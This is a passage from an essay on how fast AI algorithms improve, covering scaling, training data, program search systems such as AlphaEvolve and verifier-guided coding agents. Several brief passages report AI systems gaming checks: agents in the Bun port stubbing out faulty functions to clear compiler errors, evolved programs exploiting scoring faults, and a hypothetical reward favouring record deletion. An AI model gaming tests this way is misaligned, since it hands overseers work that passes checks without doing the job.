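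### Gains that grow with scale

Small savings like these cannot account for a 22,000-fold saving. Gundlach and colleagues reach less than 100-fold for small networks, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test. They think most of the remainder comes from changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation.

Their main example is the replacement of the LSTM by the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A Transformer, the design behind current language models, can refer directly to any earlier token in its input. The experiments suggest that the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.093) for a modern Transformer and C^(−0.067) for an LSTM, where C is the amount of computation. Halving that loss therefore takes about 1,700 times more computation for a Transformer and about 31,000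 times more for an LSTM, so each halving multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 18. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the loss above the floor fell from 3.4 to 2.5.

The researchers extended these curves to the scale of notable 2023 models. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold saving, and all the changes they count give a total saving of 3,360-fold. But AdamW's curve was about as steep as SGD's, so the newer optimiser's advantage should stay roughly constant as models grow.

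These totals are uncertain because they are extrapolated from experiments whose largest Transformer had only 29 million weights. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total saving would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves stayed the same at small scale. In a review for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, Ho calls this kind of extrapolation heroic, but he thinks the results lend considerable support to the idea that scale explains much of the measured progress.

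### Choosing the size of a model

Another gain that grew with scale came from correctly solving a small optimisation problem. A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger network and more training text. The problem is to find the network size N and amount of text D that minimise the loss in the scaling law, given that the computation, about 6ND operations, must equal the budget. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured large networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that network and text should grow together, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis.

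With a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use for the 2020 rule give a network of about 50 billion weights, trained on about 43 billion tokens. The 2022 rule gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens. Following the 2022 rule could match the first network's loss with 3.7 times less computation.

Because the gains multiply, optimisation's share of the improvement can be estimated by comparing logarithms. All the networks behind the 3,360-fold estimate used AdamW, so the estimate leaves out the optimiser's 1.67-fold gain. With that gain included, the optimiser accounts for about 6 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Counting the choice of model size as optimisation too raises the share to about a fifth. The gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers is still much larger than both, and people designed the Transformer. All these models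 needed gradient descent, but improvements to it explain little of the difference between the early ones and the late ones.

### Better training data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training text, which may have mattered more than any optimiser. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers everything on the model side, including the network design, the optimiser and the learning rate. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At their largest scale, six years of better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

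The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest draws on far more of the web, and its creators trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. This also involves optimisation, but of the training data rather than the method for updating the model's weights.

Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent. Multiplying the two gains gives about 44-fold, but the joint gain they measured, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only about 15-fold over six years, so the savings seem to overlap here as well.

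The balance may differ in large models. Small networks have little capacity, so poor training text probably hurts them more. Patel and Han also think better recipes helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, which their measure doesn't capture. They used general questions in English, and they expect that a benchmark of coding problems would have given very different numbers, because different training text would improve scores on it.

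In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains left after subtracting the growth in computation. Ho largely accepts this in his review for Epoch AI. His best guess is that the computation needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and Ho doubts that their designs differ enough to explain this. One source of large savings is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train the teacher.

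Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Current coding agents also learn by reinforcement learning on tests, and Ho notes that too few developers publish their spending on later training to estimate a trend. That training also uses gradient steps, so a better optimiser would help there, but the biggest change was in the objective.

For the second premise, this means that the computation needed for training has fallen very quickly, but only a small part of the measured gain came from better optimisation methods. Optimists can accept this, but if most gains appear only with more computation, a shortage of chips or power would also slow the apparent progress in algorithms. Patel and Han also point out that most of the collections they tested were selections from the same archive of web pages, which developers can filter only to a limited extent.

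### How solver progress entered AI forecasts

Forecasters had already tried to use progress in solvers to predict progress in AI. In 2013 Katja Grace compared progress in several fields, including chess, Go, SAT and mixed-integer programming. She concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. She called her estimates optimistic because people pay more attention to problems that are improving quickly, and problems with good measures may improve faster.

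Hernandez and Brown (2020) extended her comparison in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained image classifiers from different years until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months. They compared this with Bixby's benchmarks of CPLEX and Gurobi, in which speed on mixed-integer programs had doubled every 13 months for 21 years, and suggested there might be an "algorithmic Moore's Law" for optimisation problems that attract enough interest. They warned that the solver benchmark came from Gurobi's chief executive, who had a reason to show large gains, and said they knew of no related field with faster measured progress.

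Later in 2020 Ajeya Cotra used both rates in a forecast known as Biological Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers could afford it. Better algorithms would bring that date forward, so she needed to estimate how fast they were improving. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look-back by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes her reasoning. She started from the 16-month and 13-month figures and a summary of Grace's work, then chose a slower rate. One reason was that the measured problems were narrow and had simple benchmarks that large groups of researchers could optimise directly, which nobody could yet do for an AI with human-level abilities. This is close to the pessimists' argument about software. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this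 part of the model than on any other.

The table gives these rates in the same form, along with later estimates. John Crox's figure comes from his 2025 check of similar forecasts, which used data from Epoch AI.

| Source and subject | Time to halve the computation or running time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues, mixed-integer solvers, 2001–2020 | 43 months | 22% |
| Cotra's assumption for AI | 32 months | 30% |
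| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 68% |
| Hernandez and Brown, mixed-integer solvers over 21 years | 13 months | 90% |
| Ho and colleagues, language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 180% |
| Crox, AI models | 8 months | 200% |

### What the look-backs found

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which Alexander considers at least a decade too late. He says she was close on spending and the price of computation, and attributes most of the error to her assumption of 30 percent annual improvement. Over five years, that rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement, while 200 percent gives 243-fold. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of her model predicted human-level AI in 2043, but with Crox's figures it gives 2030. The assumed rates have been tested against what has happened since, but the 2030 date is still a forecast.

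AI improved faster than even the fastest solver series, so the solver record was not an upper limit for AI, as the argument that narrow problems are easier to improve had implied. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task with most of the simple improvements already made, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve. The results on scale suggest a related explanation, since the image comparison held performance at a modest 2012 level, where gains that need a lot of computation would hardly appear.

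There was evidence of faster progress at the time. Hernandez and Brown also reported that a Transformer in 2017 matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less computation, which means the computation needed halved every six months. They thought their figure for images probably underestimated progress in the most advanced systems. Translation was much closer to today's language models than image classification or factory planning, so a forecaster who had relied on it instead of those better-documented fields would have come closer to the later estimates.

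Other readers doubt that a single number was responsible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on David Schneider-Joseph's objection to another of Cotra's estimates, that the algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and Schneider-Joseph argues that these would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten look-back suspects that social pressure favoured a respectable date, and that other numbers would have shifted to preserve it. Alexander replies that Cotra had little freedom over the rate because she had essentially one study to work from. The commenter answers that Cotra found several other ways to shorten the forecast when she later revised it.

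The 200 percent figure needs as much caution as the 30 percent figure did. It includes better data and the growing benefits of scale, neither of which has a close equivalent in solver benchmarks. It also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same methods, including mixture of experts, which roughly halves the training computation. These models become about 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Extrapolating from the LSTM comparison would therefore predict years of rapid algorithmic progress even if researchers developed no new methods.

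## Searching directly for programs

Gradient descent can train a network to write code, but an optimisation method can also search for programs directly. The third premise of the optimistic case is that finding a program is a search that optimisation methods can guide. Researchers have tried this in several ways since the 1980s, with good results on small programs but, until recently, little success on larger ones. Simple arithmetic explains much of this limit.

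### Blind search and guided search

Suppose a computer has 1,000 possible instructions and can test a billion programs a second. There are 1,000^5, or 10^15, programs of five instructions, so testing them all takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. Testing all programs of six instructions takes about 32 years. Even a speed-up of 43,500 times, like the one for Bixby's production-planning model, would add only about one and a half instructions to the length of the programs that can be searched in the same time, since log 43,500 / log 1,000 ≈ 1.5.

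Guessing more accurately helps far more than searching faster. Suppose a program needs 100 steps, and a model picks each one correctly with a probability of 0.9. All 100 are right with a probability of 0.9^100, or about one attempt in 38,000. With a probability of 0.99 per step, about one attempt in three succeeds. Cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent therefore saves as much time as making the search about 14,000 times faster.

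Real programming is easier than this, because many different programs may do the same job and a programmer can notice a mistake and go back. Noticing mistakes early greatly shortens the search. If a check could confirm each step before the next one began, the model with a probability of 0.9 would need only about 111 guesses in total, and a blind search would need at most 1,000 × 100, or 100,000.

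### Why a program's score gives little slope

The score of an unfinished program rarely shows which steps are right. In the earlier example, a function should return the larger of two numbers, x and y. Suppose each program is scored by the share of test cases it gets right, and x is larger in half of the cases and y in the other half.

| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| x | 50% |
| if x ≤ y then x, otherwise x | 50% |
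| if x ≤ y then x, otherwise y | 0% |
| if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x | 100% |

The program that scores zero would be correct if ≤ were changed to ≥. A search that keeps the highest-scoring programs would discard it and keep the program "x", which needs a whole new condition. Adding that condition to "x" leaves its score at 50 percent, and one more change is needed to raise it to 100 percent.

Larger programs give a search somewhat more slope to follow, since a program can pass the tests for some features before the others work. But the same difficulty remains within each feature, and the older methods of program search differ mainly in how they handle it.

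### Superoptimisation

A superoptimiser looks for the shortest or fastest program that computes the same function as a given program, whereas an ordinary compiler improves code without finding the best possible version. Alexia Massalin introduced the term "superoptimiser" in 1987 for a system that tried all short sequences of instructions. It ran each candidate on a few inputs, which quickly rejected nearly all the wrong ones.

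One of its best-known discoveries calculates the sign of a number x (1, 0 or −1) in four instructions, without any "if". It relies on the carry bit, which the processor sets to 1 when an addition overflows or a subtraction has to borrow:

1. Add x to itself. The carry bit is now 1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
2. Set a second number, s, to minus the carry bit.
3. Subtract both the doubled x and the carry bit from zero. The carry bit is now 0 if x was zero and 1 otherwise.
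4. Replace s with 2s plus the carry bit.

For a negative x, s goes from −1 to −2 + 1 = −1. For a positive x it goes from 0 to 1, and for zero it stays at 0. A human programmer would be unlikely to think of this.

STOKE, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2013, makes random changes to a program instead of trying every sequence of instructions. Its score takes into account how many bits of each answer are wrong, so a nearly correct answer scores better than one that is mostly wrong. It sometimes accepts a change that worsens the score, which lets it move on from a program that no single change would improve. STOKE found a version of a multiplication routine used in encryption that ran faster than the one a leading compiler produced.

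Superoptimisers have remained limited to short stretches of code, generally without loops. They can still be valuable, because a program may run its innermost instructions billions of times. But they use a program that already computes the right function as their specification. A superoptimiser could speed up a calculation in the clinic's booking system only after someone had written the system.

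### Genetic programming

Genetic programming represents each program as a tree. In the tree for "if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x", the condition and the two possible results are branches. Crossover creates new programs by swapping a branch of one high-scoring program with a branch of another, and mutation does so by replacing a branch with a random one. A population can converge on a mediocre design, so researchers usually need dozens or hundreds of runs.

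Genetic programming's best results include the patentable circuits and controllers on which Koza based his forecast. It has also produced small repairs to faulty programs, but not large software systems. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later system in the same tradition, points out that people had to design the rules for changing programs by hand, and that such rules may miss important properties of the problem. For example, a programmer who moved the clinic's code for cancelling an appointment into a program that stores appointments differently would adapt it, but crossover can move it unchanged, leaving it useless.

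### Filling in the gaps with a solver

Constraint-based synthesis doesn't need a gradient because it translates the problem into constraints for a solver. In Solar-Lezama's Sketch system, the programmer writes a specification and a partial program with holes. A SAT solver then searches for a way to fill the holes so that the program meets the specification.

Checking every possible input at once would be hard, so the system learns from counterexamples. Suppose the program should return the larger of x and y, and the partial program is "if x ≤ y then ?, otherwise ?", where each hole can contain x or y. The system might first fill both holes with x. A verifier finds that this fails when x is 1 and y is 2, because the result is 1. The next candidate must handle that case, so the first hole has to contain y. If the system now fills both holes with y, the verifier finds a failure when x is 2 and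 y is 1. These two counterexamples eliminate every candidate except "if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x", which the verifier then proves correct for all inputs.

This method benefits directly from progress in SAT solvers. Sketch completed the most complicated part of an efficient implementation of AES, a standard cipher. Ciphers suit the method well because they are short and have exact definitions. The solver's problem grows quickly with the number of holes and the length of the program. The programmer also has to supply the outline and a complete specification, which the clinic does not have.

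### FunSearch and AlphaDev

In 2023 DeepMind published two systems that used neural networks to guide the search in different ways. AlphaDev used reinforcement learning to train a network to build a routine one processor instruction at a time, with rewards for correctness and speed. Without learning from human code, it found faster routines for sorting very short lists, and the routines went into a widely used C++ library.

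FunSearch kept a population of programs, as genetic programming does, but generated new ones by prompting a language model with earlier programs that had scored well. It produced new mathematical objects and new rules for packing items into bins. According to Novikov and colleagues, it typically changed a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from the model, and gained nothing from using a larger model.

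### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. The user provides a complete but possibly crude program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with several others to serve as inspiration.
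2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model replies with edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits and scores the new program, with easy tests first so that it can drop poor candidates early.
5. It adds the new program and its scores to the database if they are promising.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so the search does not settle on one approach too soon. The original version used a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce fewer but better ideas.

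AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. AlphaEvolve started with an ordinary gradient-descent program that searched for such methods and improved it over 15 rounds of edits. It replaced Adam with AdamW, added random noise, and added a penalty for values that were not whole numbers or halves. The improved optimiser then found the 48-multiplication method.

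Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Outside mathematicians suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to present them to the system.

### Scheduling and kernels at Google

Google's data centres have to assign each incoming job to a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one, the other is stranded. AlphaEvolve was allowed to rewrite a function that ranks the suitable machines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The function it found is

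score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 8 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 cores and 40 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8, so the job goes to the first machine. On the second machine, the job would take half the free cores but only a tenth of the free memory, and much of the remaining memory might then be stranded.

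The researchers scored candidate functions in a simulator that used records of past workloads, then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not seen. After deployment, the function recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. A bad function could have wasted capacity, but it could not have sent a job to a machine unable to run the job, because another part of the system had already excluded those machines.

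AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel (a small program that runs on a specialised chip) that multiplies the large matrices used in training Gemini. The kernel divides each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on many details of the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size, which made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Judging by these two figures, the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. The choice of tiles does not affect the mathematical operation, so again the search could not easily break anything. The search took days, while engineers had needed months for this kind of tuning.

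Google measured these gains itself, and Google Cloud now promotes AlphaEvolve to businesses. The scheduling result is still unusually good evidence, because Google measured it on real machines after the search had finished. Such modest percentage gains are worth having at Google's scale, but a clinic would hardly notice them.

### Models that improve solver formulations

*FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to the formulations that solvers receive. As Bixby's examples showed, two mathematically equivalent formulations can take very different amounts of time to solve. *FormuEvo* uses a language model to rewrite formulations and the solver's running time to score them.

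The system starts with eight versions of a formulation and produces eight new ones in each of five rounds. It runs every version on 100 small instances and rejects any that do not give the known best answer. To help make up for the missing slope, the language model also reads the solver's statistics and suggests why a version is slow. For example, a huge number of branches may mean that the solver is examining many equivalent solutions.

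On large travelling salesman problems, the formulation the search found took 3.9 seconds on average, while the best human-designed one took 8.3. Without the diagnosis of solver statistics, the search only found a formulation that took 6.5 seconds. The search cost about $2 in model fees. One human-designed formulation gives the tightest known bounds in theory, but the solver could not finish any of the 100 large instances with it in ten minutes.

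The gains varied widely between problems. On large quadratic assignment problems, which involve placing facilities to reduce the traffic between them, the new formulation was less than 10 percent faster than the best existing one. The paper's headline speedup of 5.5 times comes from a puzzle based on a mathematics olympiad question, with only four test instances.

This is a clear case of a machine taking over expert work in optimisation, but a person still has to describe the problem and supply an initial formulation. The automatic check also requires knowing the right answers to the small instances in advance.

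### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. By the company's own measurements, the models made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. The task is closer to a coding agent's ordinary work than AlphaEvolve's fixed loop is, since the model can choose what to try and when to measure it.

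A 17-fold improvement in under a year is very large compared with the solver record. But it reflects how much faster the models made one piece of code, so it doesn't measure how much better they became at programming. The task also leaves little room for misunderstanding, because the original code defines what the new code must do and the score is based on running time.

| Task | What the search could change | Score | Reported gain |
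|---|---|---|---|
| Google's job scheduling | One function that ranks machines | Use of capacity in a simulator | 0.7% of capacity recovered |
| Google's matrix kernel | The rule for choosing tile sizes | Running time | 23% faster |
| Yuan and colleagues, travelling salesman | The formulation of one problem | Solving time | About 2 times faster |
| Anthropic's training-code task | The code that trains one small model | Running time | About 52 times faster |

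In all of these, a working program limited the search to a small region, and a computer could score each attempt with little computation. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on automatic scoring, and say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside its scope.

### Comparing evolution with plain sampling

The success of these systems could come from their search methods or from the language models inside them. One way to find out is to ask the same model for many programs, without showing it earlier attempts, and keep the best. If this works as well as the full system, the evolutionary search contributes little.

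When Novikov and colleagues removed evolution from AlphaEvolve, its results on matrix multiplication and one geometry problem became clearly worse. Evolution appeared to help less in later comparisons with similar systems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four of them. A slightly more elaborate method, which showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

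The comparison also depends on how effort is measured. An evolutionary system includes earlier programs in its prompts, so each new candidate takes more tokens to produce. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that a candidate used nearly six times as many tokens in an evolutionary system as in plain sampling. Studies that give each method the same number of candidates therefore give evolution far more computation.

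Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary methods with plain sampling on five tasks, which gives 15 comparisons. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution was ahead by 5 percent or less in 11 of them and slightly behind in one. The researchers had first removed programs that exploited faults in the scoring. On one task, scheduling 300 database transactions, the apparent winner had scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three.

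The other three comparisons involved the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Evolution was 23 to 28 percent ahead on these. Oved and colleagues think this is because repeated edits to a good program keep improving the result on that problem, whereas on the other problems a fresh attempt is almost as good. They acknowledge that their budget favoured sampling, which had nearly stopped improving while evolution was still improving. A longer test might have shown a larger advantage for evolution.

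### What the evolutionary runs changed

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary systems. About 30 percent of the lines that the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. Each run had 100 rounds, but the final program typically descended from the starting one through only four to six changes. Most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result.

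Much of the later progress on the mathematical problems came from adjusting constants. The researchers took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned their constants with Bayesian optimisation, a standard numerical method that uses the results so far to choose which values to try next. With just 24 trials each, 13 of the tuned programs matched or beat the best program from the complete run. Numerical optimisation is therefore useful in program search, but mainly for setting the constants once another method has found a suitable structure.

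Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 prompts that had led to a new best score during a run, and gave each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically achieved 76 percent of the original score. So it could often find good solutions without repeating the long search, though the prompts did contain programs from that search.

Edits that brought in an existing software library were the most likely to improve a program. These edits were uncommon and the automatic labels for them were unreliable, so the finding is tentative. If it holds, part of the language model's contribution is information about which problems human programmers have already solved.

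### Choosing where to search

People also contribute by deciding which programs the search can consider. In one problem that Gideoni and colleagues tested, the goal is to find the lowest possible upper bound on a quantity from Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve and all the simpler methods lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and be easier to optimise. Every method then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as any search had made with the old formulation.

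Hints also affect how well these systems perform. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with a prompt full of expert advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, similarly found that a good formulation or a mention of the right theorem could determine whether the system got stuck.

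Finding a good set-up can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they saw early results. These users were specialists working on problems with a numerical score, yet they had the same difficulty that Brooks described in software clients.

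A language model might learn to make these choices too. Models already rewrite formulations for solvers, and the experiments don't show that they can't redesign a mathematical problem or its scoring function. But a system that can change its own scoring function needs another way to tell whether the new function is better.

### Better search or better guesses

Most of the evidence suggests that knowledge learned from human code and text made program search practical. The older methods had populations, mutations and clever scores, but they changed code without using any information about its purpose. Plain sampling from a language model now comes close to elaborate evolutionary methods on most of the tasks in these comparisons. AlphaEvolve needs about a thousandth as many samples as FunSearch did. It uses stronger models and gives them more information. We can't tell how much each change contributed,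 but both improve the guesses more than they improve the search.

Search methods still matter in some cases. They gave a real advantage on the Heilbronn problem, and AlphaEvolve did far better than the cheaper methods on a problem about packing spheres in 11 dimensions, probably with a much larger budget. AlphaDev shows that a search can succeed without any human code when the program is short enough. Yuan and colleagues obtained good formulations with three different language models and credit their search framework, but all three models had probably learned from the same textbooks, which could also explain the result.

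Premise 3 is therefore true, though optimists usually present it somewhat differently. Optimisation does guide the search for programs, but most of the guidance comes from gradient descent during training, before the search for a particular program begins. On unusual software, such as Karpathy's nanochat, good guesses are probably rarer, so the search has to try more programs. A language model can also propose programs for the clinic when nobody has written a scoring function, but the search then can't select among them.

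## Whether good software can be turned into a score

Selecting among candidate programs requires a way to score them. The fourth premise of the optimistic case is that automatic checks can measure how good software is, so its quality can serve as an objective. Karpathy's rule about verifiable tasks depends on the same idea. Agents have completed several enormous projects with good tests to guide them, which supports the premise, but close examinations of code that had passed its tests have produced evidence against it.

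### Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

Developers use automatic checks to train coding models through a method known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Suppose the task is to let a receptionist cancel an appointment and free the slot, and a set of tests serves as the verifier. One round of training has five steps:

1. The model makes eight separate attempts. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
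2. The verifier runs the tests on every attempt. Two attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, and the other six fail and earn 0.
3. The training program calculates the mean reward, which is 2/8 = 0.25.
4. It subtracts the mean from each reward, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25.
5. It adjusts the model's weights to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

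In symbols, the last step is

θ ← θ + η × (1/8) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p_θ(attempt i),

where Aᵢ is the reward of attempt i minus the mean, and ∇ log p_θ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. Many versions also rescale A or limit the size of the step.

If none of the eight attempts passes, the mean is 0, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already has some competence, as well as a verifier. A model that succeeds one time in four has about a 90 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while a model that succeeds one time in a thousand has less than a 1 percent chance. This is why Erdil and colleagues want to start with records of professionals at work.

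The verifier's result is also the only information about quality that the method uses. Suppose 5 percent of the model's attempts cancel the appointment properly, while 20 percent delete the patient's whole record. Deleting the record also frees the slot, and no test checks for deleted records, so both kinds of attempt earn the same reward. Because the deletions are four times as common, training initially strengthens them about four times as much.

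### The Bun port

Bun is a widely used program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. In Zig, programmers decide when to release each piece of memory, and their mistakes had caused a steady stream of leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

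Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. Typically, one copy translated a file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and another applied the corrections. The first full translation did not work, and at one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents worked through these and then through the failing tests. In the two days after the first run of the full test suite, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Eventually every test passed on all six platforms. On one of them, the tests make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

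People supplied the test suite, which happened to suit the job because its language did not depend on the one Bun was written in. Sumner also spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, and for most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one point the agents were removing compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. They stopped after he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

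Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success. But Anthropic relies on the result. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. One came from an assertion, a check that programmers leave in their code to catch mistakes, which also did some useful work. In Zig that work happened in every version of the program, but Rust removes such assertions from the released version, and the work was lost with them. In another case, an agent left in a temporary value that lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from about 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The tests had passed despite both faults.

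Kelley (2026), who leads the Zig project, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anyone should trust a test suite to check a million new lines of code when it had missed so many bugs in the old version. This is a good objection to treating the tests as a complete measure of quality, but the port could succeed without such a measure. The new version mainly had to behave like the old one, and Rust's compiler added a second check aimed at the memory bugs that the tests had missed. According to Sumner, the new version fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the last Bun release written in Zig.

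### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch in early 2026, without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, for just under $20,000 in model fees. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99 percent of most standard compiler test suites.

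Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent most of his effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests. He found that the verifier had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Linux was particularly difficult because it gave a single result for thousands of files. Every agent ran into the same bug, and their fixes overwrote one another.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A script compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If not, the script could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files, and it made progress visible again by replacing one all-or-nothing result with many smaller ones.

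The programs that the finished compiler produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisations off, and the compiler's own code was much worse than an expert would write. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not fully solve this despite trying hard. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) relays a review by Chris Lattner, who has worked on the C compiler Clang. Lattner was generally impressed, but concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation.

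### Greenblatt on tasks that are easy to check

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that agents can often do very large software tasks if the results can be checked easily and with few resources, and the work needs few new ideas. He gave his agents two projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. He judges that they completed 3 to 12 months' worth of that work. One of the programs came close to beating a large commercial product in some respects, but it lacked features and had bugs. He does not name the projects, so others cannot check these estimates.

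Greenblatt gave the agents one or two hours' worth of written guidance on what to pursue, which measures to use and which tools to build on. He also had to remind them of their priorities, tell them to keep going when they declared the work finished, and ask them to tidy their code. The code was still poor, although he has since developed methods that he thinks would have made most of it acceptable.

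According to Greenblatt, an AI company can use an easy check to train the model, and the agent can use it during the job by writing tests, running them and fixing whatever fails. Most mistakes then do little harm because the agent finds them later. Greenblatt thinks this second benefit is larger. Agents do much worse on tasks they cannot easily check themselves, even when the company could grade such tasks in training. So if an AI company found a way to grade practice versions of the clinic's booking system, the clinic would gain only part of the benefit.

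For both Bun and the C compiler, existing software had largely settled what the new program should do. Greenblatt likewise finds agents especially good at making replacements for existing programs. These results would be directly relevant if the clinic wanted its existing booking system rewritten in a newer language. But if it uses a paper diary, its staff have yet to write down most of what the new system should do.

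### Early automatic bug repair

Well before language models could write software, researchers discovered how misleading a test suite can be. GenProg used genetic programming to repair bugs. It started with a faulty program, some tests that the program passed and at least one that it failed, then changed the program until it found a version that passed them all. According to squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, it needed no formal specification and repaired many kinds of fault, including infinite loops and security holes. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

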